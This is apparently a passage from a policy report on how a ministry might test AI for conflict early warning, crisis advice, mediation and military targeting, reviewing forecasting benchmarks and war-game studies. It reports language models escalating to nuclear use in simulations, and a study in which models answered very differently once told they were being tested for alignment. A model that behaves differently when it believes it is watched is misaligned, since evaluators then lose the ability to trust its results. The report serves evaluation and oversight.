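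A model that relies on past violence is weak where there has been none, and it tends to predict repeats. For the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023, VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in 19 squares, but only 7 squares reached that number. *The geometry of conflict* (2026), whose own model predicted 8 squares, reports that the VIEWS map closely resembled a blurred copy of the previous year's. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) reports that, during rapid changes in 2015, another model missed the spread of fighting in Mali and along the border between Sudan and South Sudan. It also kept predicting violence in north-eastern Nigeria after an army offensive had driven Boko Haram back. The paper defends some of those false alarms because the long-term danger in Nigeria had never gone away, which is a fair defence of a risk map but a weaker one of an early-warning system.

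Corrado Scognamillo, who works on crisis risk at the UN Development Programme, told The Economist that his team finds three public models, including VIEWS and CAST, useful only once strife is under way. He considers all models unreliable for predicting the onset of new conflicts. PRIO's list of the ten countries with the highest expected battle deaths in 2026 does not include Iran, which was at war with the United States by the spring. A list of expected deaths is not an onset forecast, and one omission proves little, but this was the kind of war a foreign ministry would most have wanted warning of.

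### Language models against skilled forecasters

Language models were poor at early warning until recently. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) asked GPT-4, already an old model by then, to predict whether conflict in a country would escalate, ease, stay stable or stay absent. It was right 27% of the time for Ethiopia and 17% for Somalia. It was right 75% of the time for Sudan, but the accompanying scores are exactly those of a model that gives the same answer every month. Giving it retrieved information did not raise its accuracy for any of the five countries tested.

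On general questions, AI forecasting has changed quickly since then. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, set bots against professional forecasters in four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025. The professionals finished ahead each time, with their largest lead in the last contest, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. In February 2026, Metaculus still put its professionals ahead but projected that AI systems would overtake them by mid-2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

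In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI models had likely matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, its running test of questions whose answers nobody yet knows. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and the test uses the median forecast of a group of them as its human standard. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a p-value of 0.41 for the comparison between this standard and the entry from the company Cassi AI. If the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. The institute does not claim that AI is better.

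Then, on 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. AIs also took second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan working alone, built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. The article adds that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and that a four-month contest does not test forecasts over years.

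Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the parity claim because the superforecasters made their forecasts in a single round in 2024, so AI systems are being compared with a human benchmark that has not been updated since. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound, and the institute plans a new human round this autumn. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examines the ForecastBench questions that come from prediction markets, where forecasters receive the current market price along with the question. Of the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard in August, 442 did worse than that price, and none clearly beat it after Dominus allowed for the number of tests. A system could therefore look skilled by copying the market price, but the crisis team will have no such price for questions about the neighbour's secret plans.

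Some of these questions are close to those that arise in crisis warning. Epoch AI notes that ForecastBench generates part of its questions from databases, including ACLED's records of political violence. The Metaculus Cup asked about the price of oil, the spread of a hantavirus outbreak and limits on data centres. In all these cases, somebody had already chosen the question, the deadline and the rule for settling the answer. A warning system has to identify for itself that the eastern border deserves a question. It also has to deal with deception, because a government planning an attack will work hard to mislead its neighbour, whereas nobody gains much by misleading a bot about hantavirus.

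The crisis team also needs forecasts that depend on its own choices, such as whether an attack becomes more likely if it calls up reserves. The Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. That test was about a year old when the article appeared, and the systems have improved since, but nobody has yet shown that their success on ordinary questions carries over to conditional ones.

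Still, the tournament results should make a sceptic more open to AI early warning. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI firms, attributes the gains mostly to patient research. For example, one agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. An understaffed warning desk could use this help whether or not AI has reached parity.

### Movements and intentions

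Analysts can train a model to recognise tanks by labelling thousands of satellite images, and can then check its results, but they have no such images of a leader's intentions. A leader who has sent troops may not even have decided whether to use them. In early 2022, governments that could all see the Russian forces around Ukraine still disagreed about their purpose.

*AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), by Dennis Phua of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, gives the example of China's Joint Sword exercises around Taiwan in May 2024. Taiwan reported the aircraft and ships, but it remained unclear whether they were a political signal, an attempt at coercion or preparation for war. Phua worries that AI will speed up detection but not interpretation. Leaders will then take precautions before they understand what they are seeing, and the other side will respond to those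 precautions. This could happen even with a perfectly accurate detector.

Balakrishnan and colleagues add that some decisions are impulsive or opportunistic. A model may identify a country as volatile, but it could not have predicted that a Tunisian fruit seller would set himself on fire and trigger the Arab Spring. They compare this to a forest fire, where one can track the dry wood and predict the fire's path without knowing when somebody will strike the match.

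An adversary can deceive a warning system by concealing his activity, for example by moving at night or keeping his radios silent. He can also fake activity, as the Allies did in 1944 when they used dummy equipment and invented radio traffic to suggest a landing at Calais. Image-recognition software trained to identify tanks by their shape may count an inflatable one. An adversary can also corrupt the sources that supply the system's data. The Economist quotes the head of an intelligence firm who says that disinformation campaigns are reducing the predictive value of social media, a source that many forecasting systems rely on.

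An attacker can also hide its preparations behind repeated exercises. Egypt mobilised repeatedly before October 1973, and each harmless exercise made the next one look more ordinary to Israeli analysts. If a neighbour holds 30 exercises with the same rail movements and attacks under cover of the 31st, a model trained on the first 30 will likewise have learned that these movements are safe. The ministry should therefore include deliberate deception in its tests, with a team that knows how the system works and tries to fool it.

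### The KGB's RYAN programme

The Soviet Union tried computer-aided strategic warning in the 1980s. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, announced a worldwide effort to detect preparations for a Western nuclear strike. It was called RYAN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". KGB officers abroad received lists of signs to watch for, such as lights burning late in government buildings. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later published the instructions with the historian Christopher Andrew. They included an order to monitor the price paid to blood donors, although British donors were unpaid.

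According to Gordievsky, his colleagues in London did not believe an attack was coming. They reported alarming details anyway, because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow then treated the reports as confirmation.

The KGB also had a computer model, which the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described in a secret 1990 report. It weighed about 40,000 pieces of military, economic and political data and expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. The KGB thought the Soviet Union was reasonably safe at 60%, but by 1984 the figure had fallen to about 45%. The decline gave an already worried leadership more cause for worry, although the model measured only relative strength and could not show whether anybody planned to attack.

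Historians disagree about how much harm RYAN did. The advisory board thought that Soviet leaders may have taken the danger of a surprise attack seriously. Simon Miles argued in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that they did not fear an imminent strike during NATO's Able Archer exercise in November 1983. Either way, the programme was a poor test of its own premise. It collected signs of an attack and rewarded the officers who found them, while a quiet month could always mean that the enemy was waiting. A modern system would repeat the mistake if its designers let it search only for evidence of hostility, or if the people who supply its data knew what their superiors hoped to see. It would help to ask the system for the best innocent explanation of each warning, and to score that explanation too.

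### Early adoption and the problem of response

Early warning at the lowest degree of delegation is perhaps the strongest candidate for early adoption in this field. If a system flags a quiet border for an analyst to check again, the ministry loses a morning's work. The benefit may be large in places that nobody watches closely. According to Hindustan Times, a team of human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week to answer one question, while the firm FutureSearch takes ten minutes and charges a few dollars. UN agencies and the Dutch foreign ministry already use CAST, and the EU's diplomatic service uses VIEWS.

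The fullest assessment from a government point of view is by Balakrishnan and colleagues. They wrote it for the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American group that promotes the use of AI in national security, and CETaS, a security centre at Britain's Alan Turing Institute. They concluded in April 2025 that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints, because data are scarce and inconsistent and individual leaders are hard to model. They saw promise in using AI to track indicators of conflict risk more accurately and to set out possible outcomes quickly after a shock, especially in regions that intelligence services neglect.

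They recommend starting with better data, then giving analysts a set of separate models to compare, and only later attempting a single large simulation. They say the models in the second stage need only be thought-provoking, not accurate. That is acceptable for a tool that raises questions, but it would be dangerous if a minister received the output as a finding. They estimate that the second stage alone might need 1,200 to 1,300 people and $240 million to $460 million a year.

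One proposed test is whether a model could have predicted Pearl Harbor or the attacks of 11 September 2001 from the information available beforehand. This test needs changing for language models, because their training data includes accounts of what happened. *AI forecasting in 2026* is sceptical of claims that AI matches superforecasters when those claims depend on questions already settled, because information about the answers can leak into the test. A ministry should date and store the system's forecasts before the events, which is slower but keeps knowledge of the outcomes from affecting the results.

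Harm also stays low only if a warning leads to nothing more than an extra look by an analyst. Before anyone acts on an AI warning, Phua proposes asking whether the response is visible to others, whether it is reversible, whether it creates commitments that are hard to undo, and whether it narrows later options. Having analysts check the images by hand raises none of these four concerns, but calling up reserves is at least visible to others. Publishing a warning can also do damage. Scognamillo fears that predictions of unrest will tempt some governments to crack down in advance. When the International Organization for Migration forecast in April 2026 that 304,362 people in Somalia would have to leave their homes within three months, it published the map at reduced resolution, apparently to protect those people.

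The main objection to early adoption is that people often fail to act on the warnings they already have. *Promise of machine learning in violent conflict forecasting* cites the apathy before the 1994 Rwandan genocide as a case in which people knew of the danger and failed to respond. The article also notes that the United Nations lacked proper structures for collecting and analysing information. Better forecasting might therefore have helped a little. Balakrishnan and colleagues see a further risk that an earlier warning gives policymakers a reason to postpone action. Hirblinger (2026), writing about conflicts linked to climate change, wants donors to support locally embedded warning projects, whose members may be better placed to act than a distant ministry.

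The ministry can check its own records to see whether it lacks warnings or fails to act on them. Suppose its files cover five real attacks. Analysts warned of four, and nobody acted on three of those warnings. A perfect detector would have added one warning. For the three that nobody acted on, the ministry needed a rule about who must respond to a warning, and by when.

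## Test AI advice on crises and diplomacy

Once the crisis team in the border case believes a warning, it has to choose a response, from making a phone call to mobilising reserves. A ministry might ask a large language model to rank the options. The ministry can't score this ranking as it would score a forecast, because nobody learns what would have happened if the team had chosen differently. Researchers therefore test language models on invented crises and record what they choose.

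### How a simulated crisis works

The researchers write a scenario describing the states, their forces and what each stands to lose. They give the model a role, usually the leader of one state, and a list of actions that may range from withdrawal to nuclear war. Each action has a place on an escalation scale, which the model may or may not see. In the simplest design, the model picks one action and the test ends. In a longer game, software works out the effects of all the moves, reports them to the players and starts the next round.

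A language model chooses its words partly at random, so given the same prompt it may choose to call up reserves in one run and make a telephone call in another. Researchers therefore repeat each test and report how often the model chose each action.

The result of a test partly depends on the actions available to the model and the rules for winning. If the rules reward whichever side escalates further, a model that escalates may just be playing the game well.

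### The first tests

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models by letting them run several invented countries at once. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. Arms races developed, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. It also cites a 2025 study that found similar risks in 12 newer models, including models that reason at length before they answer.

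Max Lamparth and colleagues added a human comparison in *Human vs. Machine* (2024) by giving national security experts and language models the same invented crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' choices shifted when the scenario changed. Most later studies don't compare models with experts.

### Payne's nuclear crisis games

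*AI Arms and Influence*, a February 2026 paper by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, reports a much more detailed test. Payne set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against one another. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

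In each turn, a model went through three steps:

1. It assessed the situation and how far it could believe the opponent.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement.

Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions described in words. Each action had a hidden value, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. To represent accidents, the software occasionally replaced a nuclear-level action with one up to three steps higher. Only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

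The table shows the share of its games in which each model reached each level, with Payne's names for the levels.

| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical use (450 or more) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic threat (850 or more) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

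The bottom row covers three events. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident generated by the software raised its choice from a lower level. Claude never reached it, but each model has only 14 results (a game against itself counts twice). By the rule of three, zero occurrences in 14 results is compatible with a true rate of about 20%.

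No model made a concession, although eight were available, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action any model chose was to return its forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times in about 650 moves.

### What happened in 95% of the games

Press accounts used the 95% figure for two different things. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) uses it for signalling and threats. *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* (Tom's Hardware) uses it for nuclear strikes, which it reports in 20 of the 21 games.

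Both versions come from Payne's paper. In his results, he reports that at least one side used nuclear signalling in every game and both sides did in 95%. He later writes that 95% of games saw tactical nuclear use, but his category for tactical use includes every action valued at 450 or more. Two of those actions, at 850 and 950, are threats to attack cities or preparations to do so. A model that went straight from conventional war to such a threat would count as having used a nuclear weapon, so the number of games with an actual strike may be lower than 20. The safest reading is that nuclear signalling occurred in every game, and actions at or above the level of a tactical strike occurred in nearly every game.

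The press misreported another figure. In *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, Jacobs reports that in 86% of games the models chose actions that went beyond what they had reasoned was appropriate. In Payne's paper, 86% is the share of games in which the software inserted at least one accident.

A share of games also sounds more alarming than a share of moves. Payne's appendix counts 28 moves at 450 or above with another turn after them. Even if both sides' last moves in every game had also been that high, the total would be 70 out of 658 moves, or 11%. A game had about 31 moves on average. If each had an independent 10% chance of reaching that level, the chance of at least one in a game would be

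1 − 0.9³¹ ≈ 0.96.

Moves in a crisis are not independent, but the calculation shows how a fairly rare choice can appear in almost every game. The opponent de-escalated after only four of those 28 moves, or 14%. The paper's main text gives 18%, which is another reason to treat its percentages as approximate.

### Deadlines

Nine of the games were open-ended, apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, which the models knew about. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models and won six of its eight games with a deadline. The median of the highest level it reached in each game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. In one game, the side that held more territory after 15 turns would win a mining concession. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, reasoned that it would have no later chance to recover, and won with a limited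 nuclear strike.

The games with deadlines also had different stories, such as an imminent enemy first strike, so Payne could not fully separate the effects of the deadline and the story. But he reports that in earlier rounds without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 held back in the first-strike story too, which suggests that the deadline made a difference.

This is probably his most useful finding for a ministry. Tong Zhao of Princeton, whom Jacobs quotes, expects military planners to have stronger incentives to rely on AI when time is extremely short. A model that seemed restrained in tests without a deadline could lose that restraint when officials rely on it most. The ministry should test any AI adviser for the border team with a six-hour limit in the prompt.

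### Rules that reward escalation

In Payne's game, the side that takes the more escalatory action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, so conceding loses territory. A lead of five points wins. Threats against cities count in full only after someone has used a tactical nuclear weapon, so using one makes later threats more valuable. In the first-strike scenario, the models were told that failure to strike first meant certain destruction and that success required "decisive nuclear action", so their use of nuclear weapons partly reflected their instructions.

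The rules do not explain everything, though. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a dispute over alliances, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. In one first-strike game, Claude noted significant gaps in the intelligence about the coming attack, opened by returning its forces to their starting positions, and later won. The games are therefore decent evidence that models differ from one another and that context changes their behaviour, but weak evidence of how violent any of them would be in other circumstances.

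In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players fight over a border between two nuclear-armed countries. They conclude that we don't yet know where AI escalation comes from.

### The same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, published in August 2026, comes closer to testing advice. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI, asked models to recommend a course of action to a state. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 short scenarios. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed state in a crisis could take no forceful action, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons. The other 75 concern arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Eight models answered every version of every question five times, giving about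 380,000 answers in all.

Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers on escalation, and threatening to use them in 8% to 22%. GPT-5.2, which took part in both studies, almost never recommended nuclear use here, but it reached the level of a tactical strike in all eight of its games with a deadline in Payne's study. Quoting only one of these results would be misleading, but they don't contradict each other, because a multi-turn game gives a model far more chances to escalate than a single question does, and Payne's rules rewarded escalation.

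The five answers to the same escalation question were identical only 43% of the time. The models may be more consistent than this suggests, since a model that chose the same option 85% of the time would give five identical answers in about 44% of cases (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44). It is more worrying that for 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, which an official who asked only once would not notice. Consistency also does not guarantee restraint, as Gemini gave the most consistent answers but recommended nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9% of cases.

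The models' advice depended on which state they were advising. On average, the eight models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers for North Korea and about 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and some of the differences may be appropriate. They also added sentences to the prompts that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike. These additions significantly increased the share of nuclear recommendations for three models, by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 each for GPT and GLM.

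Language can also affect a model's advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the same nine rounds of a conflict and asked each for its move in the tenth. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer when asked directly. The test therefore shows what models do in a game, and an official who asked directly might get a refusal.

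### One sentence about a test

A supplier will probably show the ministry results from safety tests. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) gives a reason to ask for the exact wording of those tests. Chupilkin asked 20 models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war to change another government's policy. The wars varied in five features, each either low or high: the chance of success, support at home, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Each model rated all 32 combinations ten times.

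He then repeated everything with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start. Willingness fell for all 20 models, from an average of about 21 to 7. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview went from 27 to almost zero.

The sentence also changed which factors most influenced the ratings. Without it, the chance of success had the largest influence for 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian deaths had the largest influence for 12 models, mostly because success and domestic support counted for less. There is only weak evidence that civilian deaths themselves counted for more, and military deaths and economic cost also counted for less.

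Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone. His scenarios also leave out any enemy, history or alternatives to war. But the comparison is clean, because only one sentence differed. A ministry should therefore run its own tests in the form its officials would use, with no mention of testing or values, and compare the results with the supplier's.

### Models and students in the same simulations

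Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six models with people in four simulations that universities in the United States had run for their students. The simulations covered an American wildfire, the Arctic, the Middle East, and tensions between the United States, China and Taiwan. Each group of students played a country or organisation and picked one economic, one security and one political action per round from a short list.

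In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students between 25% (Grok) and 54% (Gemini) of the time. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%, about the same as the 17% to 33% expected from choosing at random among the three to six options on each list.

The comparison was not quite fair, because the students discussed the results of the first round before they chose again, while the prompt asked the models for both rounds in a single answer. The models may have diverged from the students because they weren't given those results. The study also doesn't show how often two groups of students would have agreed with each other. If they agreed 40% of the time, a model that matched the students half the time would be doing well.

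Both the models' and the students' actions became more severe in the second round, but the models explained their choices mostly in terms of stability and cooperation. Someone who read only the explanations might have missed the escalation.

### Playing a leader and advising one

Payne's models played two leaders, one of whom was unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take high risks, and Gemini's reasoning often began from that role. A model that makes rash moves for a rash character is playing its role well. An official who asks for advice wants the options, the assumptions behind them, and a warning about anything the team has overlooked. A model may also give bad advice unrelated to escalation, by misreading a treaty, leaving out the best option, or agreeing with whatever the official already seems to want. These simulations were not designed to measure such failures.

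These tests also have no right answers, as Jensen and colleagues say of their own benchmark. Escalation is sometimes the better choice, though readers tend to treat it as failure. In October 1973, an earlier call-up of reserves would have served Israel better than restraint. A model that always advised patience would do very well in most of these tests but would have been wrong then. Ideally, researchers would compare the models with states that faced similar situations. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) takes a step in this direction by comparing models' actions with a record of how states behaved in territorial disputes involving superpowers from 1945 to 2015. However, the record only shows what states did, which was not always wise.

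The ministry could build a better test from its own files. It would choose perhaps 20 past crises, including some that called for force or mobilisation, and remove names and anything learned later. Experienced officials and the model would each write a page of advice on every case. A panel that did not know who had written which page would then mark them for factual errors, missing options and unstated assumptions. The ministry should put each case to the model ten times, with and without a deadline, and in several wordings. The crisis team needs to know if the model recommends mobilisation in six runs and a telephone call in four.

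An institution that tests a model's advice would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model. The version of Claude in Payne's games dates from May 2025, and Chupilkin was testing its successors by the summer of 2026. A supplier may also add instructions, documents and tools that change a model's behaviour, so Jensen and colleagues recommend evaluating the complete system. Even the complete system produces only text, and the effect of that text depends on how officials respond to it, so experiments with people are also needed.

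### Drafts and proposals

In diplomacy, people usually have more time to check AI output. Foreign ministries already use language models for routine work. Since 2024, for example, the US State Department has had an internal chatbot, StateChat, which staff use to translate, summarise and draft. The Russian envoy Kirill Dmitriev has used AI to adapt draft agreements, which is the same sort of work with higher stakes.

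Drafting is easier to test than crisis advice because a draft can be checked against its instructions. The ministry can have two desk officers write the same text, one with the tool and one without. It can then count the hours each took, the departures from instructions and the errors that a lawyer finds. The lawyer should look especially for small changes of meaning, since a change from "shall" to "should" can go unnoticed in a fluent draft.

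Analysing a proposal requires more judgement. In the arms control part of the nuclear benchmark, models had to recommend either cooperating with an agreement or refusing to. GLM and Gemini refused about 70% of the time, while ERNIE and GPT cooperated in more than half of their answers. Claude was among the least forceful models in crises, yet it refused cooperation more often than five of the other seven. A ministry therefore can't infer from a model's caution about force that it will favour compromise.

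When Jensen and colleagues allowed "none of the above" on a small sample, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms control answers. All 14 proposed cooperation with conditions. Diplomats normally negotiate this way, but the yes-or-no options had excluded it.

### Simulating the other side

Negotiators have long asked colleagues to play the opponent in rehearsals. A language model can play this role at any hour, as often as needed, and it was trained on most of what the other government has published. In the nuclear benchmark, for example, a quarter of the reviewed answers written for China referred to its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. But a negotiator already knows the other side's published policy and wants to know where that side will compromise.

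The evidence on whether models can play realistic opponents in a rehearsal is discouraging. In Lamparth and colleagues' study, simulated players behaved much the same whether the prompt described them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. The explanations that Solopova and colleagues collected contained little adversarial reasoning, which suggests that these models would be unusually reasonable opponents. Payne's models often predicted their opponents' moves well, and 66% of Claude's predictions were within 50 points of the actual move. But the models failed at some of the decisive moments. Gemini concluded from GPT-5.2's unfulfilled threats that it was bluffing, just before a nuclear attack. GPT-5.2 attributed Claude's habit of going further than it had announced to poor self-control, although Claude's own reasoning presented it as strategy.

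A simulated counterpart can still help a delegation find objections it hasn't prepared for, but it becomes dangerous if the delegation treats the simulated concessions as a forecast. The ministry can test the model on recent talks whose records are still closed, so that it can't have learned the outcome. The model would predict the other side's position before each round, and the ministry would compare its accuracy with the desk officer's.

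### Finding common ground

A mediator looks for a text that both sides can accept. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a system for this, the Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Small groups of people in Britain wrote down their opinions on a divisive political question. The system drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and put forward the one with the broadest predicted support. The members criticised it, and the system revised it.

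More than 5,000 people took part in the experiments. They preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views moved closer together. But the human mediators were not professionals, and 56% is a modest lead. The participants also had nothing at stake and spoke only for themselves, whereas diplomats follow their government's instructions and often conceal what it would accept.

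Andrew Konya and colleagues (2025) later used similar methods with 138 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders after the attack of 7 October 2023. The process produced joint statements, including demands to world leaders, each supported by at least 84% of the participants on each side. This is impressive in wartime, but peacebuilders already believe in talking to each other, and none of the participants could make commitments for a government or an armed group.

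The United Nations has used simpler software to consult people who are not part of the negotiations. In June 2020 the office of its envoy for Yemen consulted more than 500 Yemenis online. They typed responses to open questions and voted on one another's answers, and the software sorted the results. A mediator can learn from this which ceasefire terms ordinary people would support, though the commanders who have to observe the ceasefire may want different terms.

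An AI that optimises a text for agreement may also leave the disputed point vague, because that is the easiest way to gain everyone's approval. The parties will then argue about it later, and may fight over it. Testers of AI mediation between states should therefore ask the parties separately what each clause obliges them to do. If their answers differ, they haven't really agreed. The parties will also want to know who runs the system and who can read what they tell it in confidence.

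### The Carnegie exercise and the speed of decisions

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, ran an exercise about an invented crisis over Taiwan. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (2024), by Christopher Chivvis and Jennifer Kavanagh, reports that AI advice raised new questions for the participants. Dealing with those questions could slow the decision, although advocates of AI in crisis management often promise faster ones.

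The same would happen in the border case. If the system recommends calling up reserves, the minister will ask what the recommendation is based on, whether it took account of yesterday's call with the neighbour's defence minister, and why it differs from the intelligence service's assessment. Somebody has to find the answers, and the team has only six hours. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) warns of a related danger, that AI systems will overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis.

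An exercise of this kind can reveal problems but can't measure them well. It can't show how many minutes the questions would take, or whether a team used to the system would still ask them. Some delay may also be useful, since half an hour spent questioning a recommendation to mobilise may prevent a mistake. Waiting half an hour to telephone the neighbour has no such benefit. The ministry could run the same drill with and without the adviser and record when each team makes its first call, when it orders anything the neighbour can see, and how long it spends discussing the system.

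## Test AI support for military planning and targeting

Once a government has decided how to respond to a crisis, military staff have to turn the decision into detailed plans. If the crisis team in the border case wants its aircraft out of range, they must find bases with room for them, tankers to refuel them and a safe route. If war comes, the staff will also choose targets. Much of this work is easier to test than political advice because it involves questions with factual answers, such as whether an aircraft has enough fuel to reach its new base or whether a building is a barracks. It can still be hard to find out what a building is.

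### From sensor to commander

Suppose the neighbour has hidden a missile launcher in a wood. Before anyone can attack it, people or software have to go through six steps:

1. Combine the sensor data. A radar signal, a satellite image and an intercepted radio message have to end up on one map, with some judgement about whether they come from the same vehicle.
2. Identify the object. An image-recognition model labels it a missile launcher, perhaps with a confidence score.
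3. Rank it against other possible targets, according to how much each matters to the operation.
4. Propose a plan, which names a weapon, an aircraft to carry it, and support such as tankers and jamming.
5. Check the plan. Lawyers ask whether the target is military and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. Planners ask whether the aircraft and weapons are available.
6. Pass the plan to a commander, who approves, changes or rejects it.

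The military calls this sequence the kill chain. Later steps can miss an early error, because a plan to bomb a wrongly labelled building may still have the right weapon and enough fuel. If each of the first five steps goes right 97% of the time, and nobody catches the errors, all five go right only about 86% of the time (0.97⁵). A supplier's test of one step is therefore weak evidence of how reliable the whole chain is.

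### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has tested some of these steps in a series of experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Software companies get two weeks in Las Vegas to build a tool for one planning task. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, try the tools in a simulated war. Four companies took part in the first event and six in each later one, always alongside a team of Air Force programmers. In May 2026 a larger event, MASH, combined the three earlier tasks.

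Most of the figures come from the Air Force itself. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) covers the first event. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) and *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) cover DASH 3 and MASH. Officers gave the DASH 2 results to journalists, who reported them in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) and DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*.

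| Event | Task | People without the tools | With AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decide which actions are possible and permitted against an object | Baseline | Decisions seven times faster, errors "on par" with people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, error rates similar to people's |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Generate a full course of action | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans valid | Under a minute, 97% valid for the best tool |
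| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | One crew took 50 to 60 minutes per task | The same crew did five or six tasks in that time; no error rates |

DASH 1 had the clearest design because it compared people with and without AI. Battle managers from the United States and Canada first fought a simulated battle with their usual equipment, then a similar one with the new software. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since everyone had fought one battle before using the software.

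In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Anyone checking them all in that time would have had less than 0.6 seconds for each. About 70% of the recommendations from one tool, which may have been one of these two, were valid. At that rate, 6,000 solutions would include about 1,800 invalid ones. A busy commander will look only at the top of the list, so the share of invalid solutions among the first few matters much more than the overall share, but DefenseScoop gives only the overall share.

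The errors were also hard to spot. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes an example from Major General Robert Claude, in which a tool might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy skies. An experienced planner would probably notice, but a tired one might miss the error among 300 options for the same problem.

The DASH 3 result, 97% against 48%, is the best evidence so far that AI can plan better than people, but the comparison favours the AI. The 97% is for the best of seven tools, and the 48% is for the human planners in general. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, gave other caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. He deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training and put the participants under pressure.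 One of them had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of instructions and data, but the company behind the best tool had reformatted all of it for its software.

A staff working on familiar problems with its own data would presumably do better than 48%. But staffs in real wars also face unfamiliar problems, and people under pressure forget what they read that morning, so Ohlund's remark that "the computer does not forget" describes a real advantage.

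The DASH 3 simulation also could not fully represent weather, which had caused errors in DASH 2. People had to introduce weather by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The 97% is therefore not evidence that the tools had learned to choose suitable weapons for cloudy days. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action was only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

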